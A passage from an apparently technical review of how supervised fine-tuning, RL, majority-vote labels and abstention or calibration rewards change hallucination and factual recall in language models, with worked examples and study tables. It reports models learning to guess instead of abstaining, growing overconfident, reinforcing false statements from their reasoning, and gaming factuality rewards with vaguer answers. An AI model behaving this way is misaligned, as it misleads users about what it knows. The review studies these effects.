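A set of hard questions usually covers some facts that the model can occasionally produce and others that it can't. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all of them at nearly full strength. RL learns only from the facts that appear in the model's own answers, so it filters out unknown facts without anyone having to label them.

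The direct evidence that a model's own answers make better training examples is mixed, though. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct answers. On Natural Questions, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 7 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen, but both methods scored about 25% for OLMo. Avoiding unfamiliar answers therefore doesn't by itself produce RL's gains.

Penalties for wrong answers probably explain part of those gains. RL reached 37% for OLMo, far above either form of imitation. But a lack of penalties doesn't explain why unknown facts do harm in imitation training. Self-distillation removed most of the harm, even though it uses answers supplied by the trainer and doesn't penalize wrong answers. Kang and colleagues' models were penalized for wrong answers and still learned to guess.

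The definitions of "hard" also differ. Gekhman and colleagues used ten prompts with solved examples, and many of their questions concerned obscure places and people. The RL study by Yang and colleagues used a single prompt without examples, and its questions were written by people, mostly about well-documented subjects. A fact that the model could produce with a slightly different prompt might therefore count as hard in the RL study but as known in Gekhman and colleagues' study. The grading model may also have rejected right answers to some of the RL study's hard questions. The RL study's higher sampling temperature has the opposite effect, making facts less likely to count as hard, because it was more likely to bring out rare answers.

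The RL study's hard group seems to have contained more recoverable facts than the Unknown group. PaLM 2-S got at most 3.2% of Unknown test facts right after fine-tuning on other facts, while RL corrected 6–13% of test questions that the model had failed to answer correctly in 128 samples. Better training could also explain some of the difference.

The most likely explanation combines the first and third differences. The hard questions in RL included more facts the model had stored, and the model learned only from those whose answers appeared. Penalties then increased the gain. If this is right, Yang and colleagues' advice to prioritise hard questions applies to RL but not to supervised fine-tuning, where the same questions would also teach the model facts it hasn't stored.

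None of these studies trained one model on the same hard questions with both supervised fine-tuning and RL. A useful experiment would run RL first, then split the questions by whether the model ever answered them correctly during training. Supervised fine-tuning on each group would then show whether imitation does harm only with facts the model can't produce, or with any fact that is hard for it to recall.

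## What happens when the model's own answers serve as labels?

Most of the training methods described so far need gold labels, which are expensive to collect for obscure facts. A cheaper option is to sample several answers from the model and treat the most common one as correct. In mathematics, training on these majority-vote labels often brings most of the improvement that gold labels do. They are less promising for weakly held facts, because the model's most common answer is often wrong for those facts.

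### How a vote treats a rare right answer

On the invented Lorn question, the model answered "Aarhus" in 60 of 128 samples and the right answer, "Ribe", in 12, so the majority-vote label is "Aarhus". Suppose an RL run uses groups of 16 rollouts, and one group contains "Ribe" once, "Aarhus" eight times and other towns seven times. The table shows how strongly each kind of label pushes the probability of each answer up or down.

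| Answer | Advantage with the gold label | Advantage with the majority-vote label |
|---|---|---|
| "Ribe" (1 rollout) | +3.9 | −1 |
| "Aarhus" (8 rollouts) | −0.26 | +1 |
| Other towns (7 rollouts) | −0.26 | −1 |

RL with the gold label strongly reinforces the single right answer, "Ribe", whereas RL with the vote penalises it and reinforces the error, "Aarhus". "Aarhus" will probably be even more common the next time the question comes up. If "Ribe" stops appearing altogether, RL would have no correct answer to reward, even after a later switch to gold labels.

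Drawing more samples makes this worse. "Ribe" would outnumber "Aarhus" in fewer than 1% of groups of 16, and almost never in a group of 128. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, more samples make the vote settle on the answer the model gives more often, whether right or wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on such a question, the vote is wrong about 73% of the time with 9 samples, 88% with 33 and 99% with 129.

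### What sharpening can recover

Majority-vote training is a form of sharpening. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of, as measured by a self-reward that depends only on the original model. In the case they analyse most closely, the self-reward is the log-probability that the original model gives the answer.

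One way to sharpen a model is to use RL to maximise this reward, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. The best solution is then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

The table applies this to the Lorn question, assuming that the 56 other answers name 28 towns twice each.

| Answer | Original model | β = 1 (probabilities squared) | β = 0.5 (probabilities cubed) |
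|---|---|---|---|
| "Aarhus" | 46.9% | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| "Ribe" | 9.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Other towns | 43.8% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

For short answers, this is much like lowering the sampling temperature, except that the change is permanent.

Huang and colleagues also ask how many samples sharpening needs. Their answer depends on what they call the coverage coefficient:

coverage coefficient = average over questions of 1 / (original probability of the likeliest answer)

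The Lorn question contributes 1/0.469, or about 2.1, to the coefficient. A question whose likeliest answer has a probability of 1% contributes 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Halving the share of questions on which sharpening is allowed to fail quadruples the minimum number of samples. RL that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes do better.

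The coefficient measures how hard it is to find the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. By this measure the Lorn question is easy, because training can quickly make the model answer "Aarhus" every time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the most likely answer is useful hidden knowledge.

That assumption is more plausible in mathematics. A solution may be hundreds of tokens long, and choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding) often fails to produce the most likely complete solution. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. This beat greedy decoding on many combinations of models and reasoning tasks.

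Voting can improve short factual answers much less, because greedy decoding usually finds the most likely answer already. Huang and colleagues prove that it always does when that answer has a probability above one half. Yang and colleagues gained little from voting on factual questions, whether they used 8 answers or 64. So if a model learned to reproduce its own votes perfectly, its accuracy on those questions would stay close to what greedy decoding already gives. A larger gain would require training on some questions to improve the answers to others.

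### Training on claims that a probe accepts

A model's own text can make better training data than accurate text from outside, at least for long answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared the two using three models of about 7 billion parameters and three subjects: biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. The outside text came from Wikipedia. Each model also wrote ten answers per subject, which another model split into separate claims.

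The researchers then kept either the claims that the Wikipedia article supported or those that a probe of the model's hidden states predicted to be true. They treated the probe's predictions as the model's internal beliefs. A language model joined the remaining claims into a text, or substituted a refusal if none remained. To keep length from affecting the result, the researchers kept the same number of claims in each version of a text.

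The table shows how Mistral-7B then performed when it wrote biographies of people not in the training set. The number of claims is an average over the biographies it didn't refuse to write.

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
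| Model's own, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Across the three models and three subjects, training on the model's own probe-filtered claims beat training on Wikipedia text by 12 to 37 points. It also matched training on claims checked against Wikipedia or beat it by up to 8 points, even though the checked claims were more accurate. This is probably because, as earlier fine-tuning studies suggest, unfamiliar claims teach a model to assert things it can't recall. The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia check was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in text.

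The model became more accurate but gave much less information. By the figures above, the average response went from roughly 18 supported and 44 unsupported claims to about 6 supported and 2 unsupported. Keeping random claims from the model's own text, without checking them, produced about half of the total gain in accuracy, so shorter answers and refusals explain much of it. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted, so the model may partly have learned to make vaguer statements.

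The method also uses outside labels. The team trained the probes on claims about 150 to 250 other subjects per dataset, which it had checked against Wikipedia. The difference between a probe and a vote matters for weakly held facts. Gekhman and colleagues showed that a probe can rank a right answer above the wrong one that a model usually gives, so a probe might reject "Aarhus" where a vote would endorse it. The results support filtering by internal signals, but they provide little evidence about labelling by vote.

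### Why wrong votes can push a model the right way

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the Lorn example is misleading because it considers one question at a time. Training adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total to shared parameters. In the three models where they measured this, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The updates from gold labels have something in common, so they add up, while the effects of wrong labels mostly cancel if they push the parameters in unrelated directions.

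They tested this on competition mathematics with five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the same responses, they computed the updates that gold labels and votes would each cause, then compared the directions of the two updates using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error in every model. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions. The vote-based update should still have made right answers more likely on 82% of them, because of the other questions in the batch.

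Wilson and colleagues use the term misdirection (R) for the part of the vote-based update that points at right angles to the gold update, as a fraction of the gold update's size:

R² = ε × (s_e / s_g)² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong label. A single question's error has typical size s_e, and its gold update has typical size s_g. The alignment ρ_e measures how much the errors from different questions point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the gold updates. An alignment of zero means there is no shared direction.

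Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, the batch has 256 questions, errors and gold updates are equally large, and the gold alignment is 0.02. A 40% error rate is realistic for factual questions, since the greedy answers of Yang and colleagues' three models were wrong on 36–51% of TriviaQA questions before training. If the error alignment is 0.0002, then

R² = 0.4 × (1 + 101.4 × 0.0002) / (1 + 255 × 0.02) = 0.4 × 1.02 / 6.1 = 0.067

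so R is about 0.26. If the error alignment is 0.045, the factor 1.02 becomes 5.56 and R is about 0.60. The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger batch.

| Questions in the batch | R with error alignment 0.0002 | R with error alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A larger batch therefore removes most of the misdirection when the errors are unrelated, but almost none of it when they share a direction.

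Both error alignments are realistic. The lower one is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for voting errors in Qwen3-4B. The higher one is close to what they found when they corrupted gold labels by a rule, reversing the verdict on the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. Reversing 20% of verdicts this way lowered the cosine with the gold update to 0.29, while reversing 20% at random left it at 1.

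Their comparison left out questions whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, because gold labels produce no update for them. That removed 92 of the 256 questions in the main batch. This gap matters for facts because a model gets every rollout wrong for most facts it has never learned, and a vote among those rollouts usually still reinforces the most common wrong answer.

Similar updates at each step don't lead to equally good models either. The team trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same questions, once with votes as labels and once with gold labels, and tested both versions on a separate set, MATH-500. After 20 steps, accuracy on a single answer had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Voting thus produced about 90% of the gain in single answers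 but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers, which matters for the Lorn error because training has to change the majority answer to fix it.

Training on majority-vote labels did correct some wrong majority answers. Of the 66 hardest test problems on which the majority had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model hadn't trained on those problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

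### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Voting can also reinforce wrong answers. In one run by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on its own majority answers to 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The share of rollouts that agreed with the majority climbed towards 100%, but the majority was almost always wrong, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The run shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, but the starting accuracy was too low for the run to show that voting destroys knowledge.

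Larger losses appear elsewhere in the same study, where the researchers used test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions with majority-vote labels. The table shows accuracy before and after this training on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options.

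| Model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1% → 23.5% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6% → 28.8% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3% → 36.9% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.8% → 28.4% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4% → 27.9% | 43.5% → training collapsed |

On MMLU-Pro, the smallest general model fell to about the level of random guessing. Initial accuracy doesn't fully predict the outcome, since Qwen2.5-3B and the mathematics model started within two points of each other but moved in opposite directions. These runs also went through the same questions 40 to 240 times, and Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse with such repetition because errors can accumulate.

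In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rose sharply with difficulty across three sets of mathematics problems. They describe the same feedback loop as in the Lorn example.

Their remedy is to give extra votes to answers that pass an outside check. A second model turns each solution into a short program and runs it to see whether the program produces the same answer. Compared with ordinary voting, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on the easier MATH-500. If a similar check approved every "Ribe" and no "Aarhus", each "Ribe" would need more than five votes to win. But a botanist's birthplace can't be calculated, so the check would have to be a search, and a trainer who can look up the answer doesn't need the vote.

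Confident wrong majorities may be rare when a model is fairly good at a task. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) introduces CANON, which also learns from votes. It samples 32 solutions, picks one that reaches the most common answer and shows it to a frozen copy of the model. The original model then learns to match the copy's predictions, token by token, without seeing the solution. The table groups 1,493 results on mathematics and science questions by the state of the vote before training. A vote is confident if at least half the samples reach the top answer.

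| Vote before training | Cases | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not confident | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, confident | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, not confident | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, confident | 41 | −3.0 points |

With 47% of its samples for "Aarhus", the Lorn question would fall just inside the group with wrong, low-confidence votes. That group gained a little on average, so a wrong vote doesn't always do harm. The large gains came from questions where the vote was already right.

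### What training on false claims does inside a model

Wrong labels might also damage whatever internal signal separates true statements from false ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small forum study, tested this in Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its author trained each model on 40,000 to 80,000 generated documents written as if one false claim were true, for example that cake batter needs frozen butter. A probe then used the model's hidden states to score how true 40 simple statements appeared, half true and half false.

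In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave true statements an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Training on false claims narrowed the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. Training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left it almost unchanged. In the smaller model, training on false claims narrowed the gap from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Refitting the probe after training didn't remove the effect.

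However, training on mathematics problems reduced the gap in the larger model to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did. These problems aren't false, so unusual training text alone may cause the change. Tens of thousands of documents that repeat one false claim also differ greatly from scattered wrong labels on short answers. If the effect occurs with a model's own errors, it would matter most for methods that filter claims with a probe, because each round of training could make the next round's filter less reliable.

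### Do the results carry over to isolated facts?

Several of the studies above used factual questions, but none of these trained on majority answers about isolated facts. Yang and colleagues used votes to answer closed-book questions but did not train on the votes. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* trained on a model's own factual claims, but chose them with a probe rather than by vote. Wang and colleagues and Gkountouras and colleagues trained on votes about GPQA questions, which offer four answer options and require reasoning as well as specialist knowledge.

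On GPQA, a science test, Gkountouras and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 43.9% to 54.6% without gold labels. When they gave the frozen copy solutions that reached the gold answer, accuracy rose to 62.5%. On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two versions scored 76.5% and 76.9%. Gold labels may therefore help more when a question depends on specialist knowledge, although one science test is weak evidence.

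Voting should probably help less on isolated facts than in mathematics, where the majority answer is much more accurate than a single answer. On AMC, Qwen3-4B's greedy answers were right 67.1% of the time and its majority answers 83.1%, so training could teach the model to reach in one attempt the accuracy that had previously taken 32. On factual questions, the majority answer is almost no better than a single answer, so the model has little to gain from imitating it.

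Most of the benefit in CANON also comes from the reasoning. When Gkountouras and colleagues gave the frozen copy only the most common final answer, the gain on AMC was 3.5 points, compared with 10.5 for a full solution. A full solution to a different problem gained 3.9 points, so the answer alone helped no more than an irrelevant example. A response to a question about someone's birthplace contains little beyond the answer, unless the model first recalls related facts.

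The case for cancellation is also weaker, because it depends on gold updates sharing a direction, and facts about different people may have little in common. In the worked example, lowering the gold alignment from 0.02 to 0.002 doubles the misdirection from 0.26 to 0.52, even though the errors remain almost unrelated. How much factual questions have in common is uncertain, since Yang and colleagues found large gains on new facts and Yue and Vance found almost none.

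Factual errors may also have more in common than errors in mathematics. A model that answers Aarhus instead of Ribe, or Belmopan instead of Punta Gorda, gives the better-known place each time. Rewarding many such answers could teach it to ignore the name in the question, the habit that Ghosal and colleagues describe. The errors would then push the model in a shared, harmful direction. Llama's greedy answers had a 70% error rate on Natural Questions. At that rate, an error alignment of 0.045 would make the misdirection as large as the gold update. Wilson and colleagues measured alignment only on mathematics, so it could be much lower for factual questions.

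Common misconceptions are probably the worst case for voting. If the training text often repeats the myth that Napoleon was unusually short, a model may repeat it in nearly every sample. The vote would then strongly favor a wrong answer, and nothing in the samples would distinguish it from a well-known truth. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions.

A developer can use a small labelled sample to check whether voting is likely to help. Gkountouras and colleagues recommend comparing the accuracy of majority answers with that of single answers, and using their method only if the majority answers are clearly more accurate. For factual questions like those Yang and colleagues tested, this rule implies that a developer should either pay for gold labels or not train on those facts.

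## Does reinforcement make a model surer of false statements?

When a majority vote supplies the label, training can reward a wrong final answer. Gold labels prevent this, but training with them can still make a model more likely to state falsehoods. If the model reasons before it answers, rewarding a right answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. And if abstaining earns nothing, the model learns to guess at questions it used to decline. Several studies have documented this extra guessing. The finding that models learn false statements from their reasoning is newer, and it is not yet clear how often this affects ordinary answers.

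### False statements beside a right answer

Suppose a model is asked where the invented botanist Edda Lorn came from, and it reasons before answering. It writes that Lorn studied in Copenhagen, catalogued the mosses of Iceland and came from Ribe, then answers "Ribe". The answer is right, but the model made up the claim about the mosses. The grader checks only the answer, and GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so the update makes the made-up claim more likely as well.

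Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such statements. They trained six open Qwen and Olmo models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. They used TriviaQA to test general knowledge, starting from the released models. They used QuALITY, which asks about particular stories and articles, to test less familiar material, and first taught the models those texts through further pretraining.

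The team chose training questions that a model got right in some of its eight rollouts but not all. From one right rollout per question, GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement, which it checked against the story or the web. It then turned the statement into a multiple-choice question. If a model had written that Mount Everest is in Arizona, the new question would ask where Everest is and offer Arizona and three other places. The team put these questions to copies of the model saved at eight points during training, and calculated

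memorization score = average rate of choosing the false statement after the update − rate just before it

They also collected false statements from 1,000 questions the models never trained on, and from rollouts with wrong final answers, which training penalises. The table gives averages over the six models, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a version of the test in which "none of the above" replaced one option.

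| Source of the false statements | Score, QuALITY | Score, TriviaQA | Change in choosing "none of the above", QuALITY | Same, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with right answers | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Held-out questions | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Rollouts with wrong answers | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |

Averaged over both datasets, models chose a false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after training had rewarded it, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for held-out statements. On TriviaQA the rate rose from about 40% to 44%, and on QuALITY from 74% to 79%. Every model showed the effect on both datasets. The effect was about as large with PPO, another common RL algorithm, and it lasted through a second pass over the training data.

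The statements from wrong rollouts serve as a control. Training penalised them, and models became less likely to choose them on TriviaQA, so the reward itself seems to cause the increase. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so a false statement that appears equally often in right and wrong rollouts should lose about as much as it gains. Training should therefore mainly strengthen false statements that happen to accompany right answers, and the 4.83 points may not apply to false statements in general.

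There are plenty of those. In samples of 200 right rollouts per model, between 27% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement.

### Retracted statements and rare successes

Models trained to reason often propose something, notice a problem and retract it, which helps them recover from mistakes in mathematics. On TriviaQA, Atmakuru and Goyal found that false statements the models retracted scored 3.8 points on average, compared with 3.9 for those they did not retract. No model showed a significant difference. A manual check found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the others were correct, and errors at that rate could not hide a large gap. The reward applies equally to the false sentence and its retraction, so the model learns both.

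Scores were highest on the hardest training questions, those with the fewest correct rollouts. One possible explanation is that GRPO gives the largest advantages to correct rollouts when they are rare. This extra weight helps RL make a weakly held fact more reliable, but it also applies to false statements in the same rollout. Another is that models know little about the subjects of hard questions, so a new false association competes with fewer true ones.

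Yang and colleagues recommended hard questions for RL because these questions produced most of the gain in accuracy. They may also do the most harm to a model that reasons before answering. Yang's models answered without reasoning, so this risk did not apply to them.

A penalty for drifting from the original model barely helped, though its weight was only 0.001. On QuALITY, it reduced the average score from 5.7 to 5.1. Yue and Vance's much heavier penalty might prevent more of the memorization, but their models gained almost nothing in recall.

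### How much the multiple-choice test can show

In a manual check of 200 TriviaQA items, about four-fifths had no true option, so the model had to pick something false. Picking the option it has seen before is then only weak evidence that it would state the falsehood unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal say as much. Three further results make the finding more convincing:

- With "none of the above" available, models still chose the rewarded false statements more often after training, by 3.9 points on QuALITY and 3.4 on TriviaQA. They chose "none of the above" 7.23 points less often, averaged over both datasets. That option rejects the statements on offer, which is different from admitting ignorance, so it measures abstention only loosely.
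- In 39 of those 200 TriviaQA items, one of the other options happened to be true. During one pass of training, the number of times the models chose the truth fell from 27 to 15, and the number of times they chose the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but here the false statement seems to have displaced a fact the model had been able to recognise.
- The researchers also measured the probability that a model gives to the false statement as text, when it sees only the original question. This rose sharply just after the update and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for held-out statements.

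The probability check matters most because it doesn't depend on a list of options. But it measures relative change. If a false statement's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, it becomes five times as likely, though users would still almost never see it.

The same single pass of training also raised accuracy on new questions by an average of about 7 points on QuALITY and 1.7 on TriviaQA.

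### How accuracy and false answers can rise together

A model can also give more false answers simply because it stops abstaining. Suppose it answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Training rewards right answers and gives nothing for abstentions or errors, so the model learns to answer everything. It corrects 6 of its 40 wrong answers. Of the 30 questions it used to abstain on, it gets 6 right and 24 wrong. Its right answers rise from 30 to 42, and its wrong answers rise from 40 to 58.

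The model's recall has improved, and its accuracy has risen by 12 points, but it also gives 18 more false answers. It answers many more questions than before, and about the same share of its answers are right (42%, down from 43%). If each wrong answer loses points, the trained model scores better only when the penalty is below two-thirds of a point. Under the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, it would score worse at any threshold above 40%.

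Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) measured the same pattern in real models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the CRAG questions and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions and two sets that require combining several facts. The table gives average percentages over the four sets when the models answered without search. Abstentions were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
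|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama | RL, abstaining scored as an error | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama | RL, abstaining scored between right and wrong | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen | Supervised fine-tuning | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | RL, abstaining scored as an error | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
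| Qwen | RL, abstaining scored between right and wrong | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

When RL training counted abstentions as errors, Llama's correct answers rose by 4.6 points and its wrong answers by 10.2. Accuracy counts only the correct answers, so by that measure the model improved. Supervised fine-tuning was even worse, because it removed abstentions and lowered accuracy.

### Does training on reasoning have the same effect?

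Developers often use RL to improve a model's mathematics and coding, without training on any factual questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that such training can also make models less likely to decline questions they can't answer. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only right answers, and tested them on questions that have no answer, such as mathematics problems with a key number missing. On one set of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. On factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located, none of the four trained models declined more than 16%.

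To remedy this, the team made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for responding "I don't know" to those. The models then declined to answer between 35% and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 on one set of 40 problems.

This remedy may not help much with weakly held facts. The wording of a question about aliens shows that nobody knows the answer, but the question about Lorn's birthplace doesn't show whether a particular model knows it. Shi and colleagues also report no results on answerable factual questions, so a model that declines 99% of the unanswerable ones might be declining many answerable ones too.

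Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared twelve models with and without extensive training in reasoning, and reported that the reasoning models hallucinated much more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of the questions truthfully, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% truthfully. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36.7% truthfully, and a reasoning model of the same size answered 6.9%.

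These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL, because most of the reasoning models were trained to imitate R1's written reasoning (distillation) and did not go through RL themselves. Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model got 11.6% on a two-choice test, where guessing should get about half right, so it may often have failed to give a usable choice. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests.

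*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) suggests that models generally hallucinate less on factual questions after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning followed by RL. Distillation alone, or RL without the fine-tuning first, did not bring this benefit. So RL doesn't always increase hallucination, and a model's earlier training may matter as much as the reward used in RL.

Li and Ng also formally prove that a simple right-or-wrong reward can leave a model stuck on a wrong answer it gives with high certainty, even when the gold label is available.

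### Rewarding abstention

The simplest way to keep a model abstaining is to score an abstention above a wrong answer. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the table above, Llama's share of right answers was 5.7 points lower with TruthRL than with RL that scored abstentions as errors, but its share of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower. For Qwen, the differences were 10.0 and 57.7 points. Compared with no training, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by only 1.1 points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen.

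This is a much better trade than ConfQA achieved with Llama-3.1-70B, probably because these small models had more blind guesses to give up.

For a weakly held fact, training strengthens both the right answer and "I don't know". Suppose a group of 16 rollouts on the Lorn question contains one "Ribe", three abstentions and 12 wrong towns. The mean reward is −0.69, which gives "Ribe" an advantage of about 2.9, each abstention 1.2 and each wrong town −0.5. If abstentions become common before "Ribe" does, the model may learn to abstain when it could have learned to recall the fact.

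The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. Wei and colleagues tested three values on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4%, while right answers fell only from 57.7% to 56.6%. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 percentage points, to 15.8%, but right answers fell by 6.1 points, to 50.5%.

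### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward for this, called RLCR:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model states 90% confidence, the expected reward is 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81) = −0.09. Stating 40% confidence raises it to 0.16. The highest expected reward for any answer is the square of its chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

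The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with paragraphs supplied, some of which lacked the information needed to answer the question. They then tested it on six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
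|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary RL, 37% of the model's answers on HotpotQA were wrong, as were 46% on the other datasets. The calibration error equals the error rate in both settings, so the model must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. On the other datasets, it had become surer of its answers without becoming noticeably more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary RL can make a model overconfident, although most of these datasets test reasoning as well as recall.

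RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and made responses nearly three times as long. It also leaves false answers in place and gives each answer a confidence score, so someone still has to decide which answers to ignore. Relying on the confidence scores would work well on HotpotQA but less well on other datasets, where the calibration error of 0.21 is still large.

### Checking the reasoning

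Under all of these rewards, a right answer can still reinforce a false statement in the reasoning that led to it. FSPO, a method from Li and Ng, addresses this by comparing each sentence of the reasoning with a supplied passage. If the passage contradicts a sentence in a successful rollout, the method reverses the sign of that sentence's advantage, so the update makes the sentence less likely. In the Lorn example, training would make the answer "Ribe" more likely and the sentence about Icelandic mosses less likely.

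The researchers used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, though ordinary RL might have produced some of that gain. In a direct comparison, FSPO led to more factual reasoning than ordinary GRPO, at about the same length. However, FSPO needs a passage to check against for every factual question, and these are hard to find for obscure facts. Checking each sentence may also penalise a guess that the model later rejects, which Atmakuru and Goyal warn could discourage useful exploration.

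In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) added a reward based on the share of statements in a model's reasoning that an outside knowledge source supports. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got five questions right both before and after training, so the drop in wrong answers came entirely from more refusals.

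That didn't reduce the number of right answers, but there were hardly any to begin with. A second model, tested on 300 Chinese questions, went from 27 right answers to 22, while its wrong answers fell from 201 to 157. The method's generous reward for refusing would encourage refusals even without checks on the reasoning. In the same experiments, one model gave slightly more wrong SimpleQA answers with TruthRL, which has no such checks, than with KnowRL, and the other gave slightly fewer. The checks may still have made the reasoning more accurate, but a count of final answers doesn't measure that.

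### Rewarding facts the model already gives

In long answers, a model can avoid errors by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that when reinforcement learning used an existing factuality score as its reward, models learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. A reward that also counted detail and relevance lowered the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points on average and increased detail by 23%.

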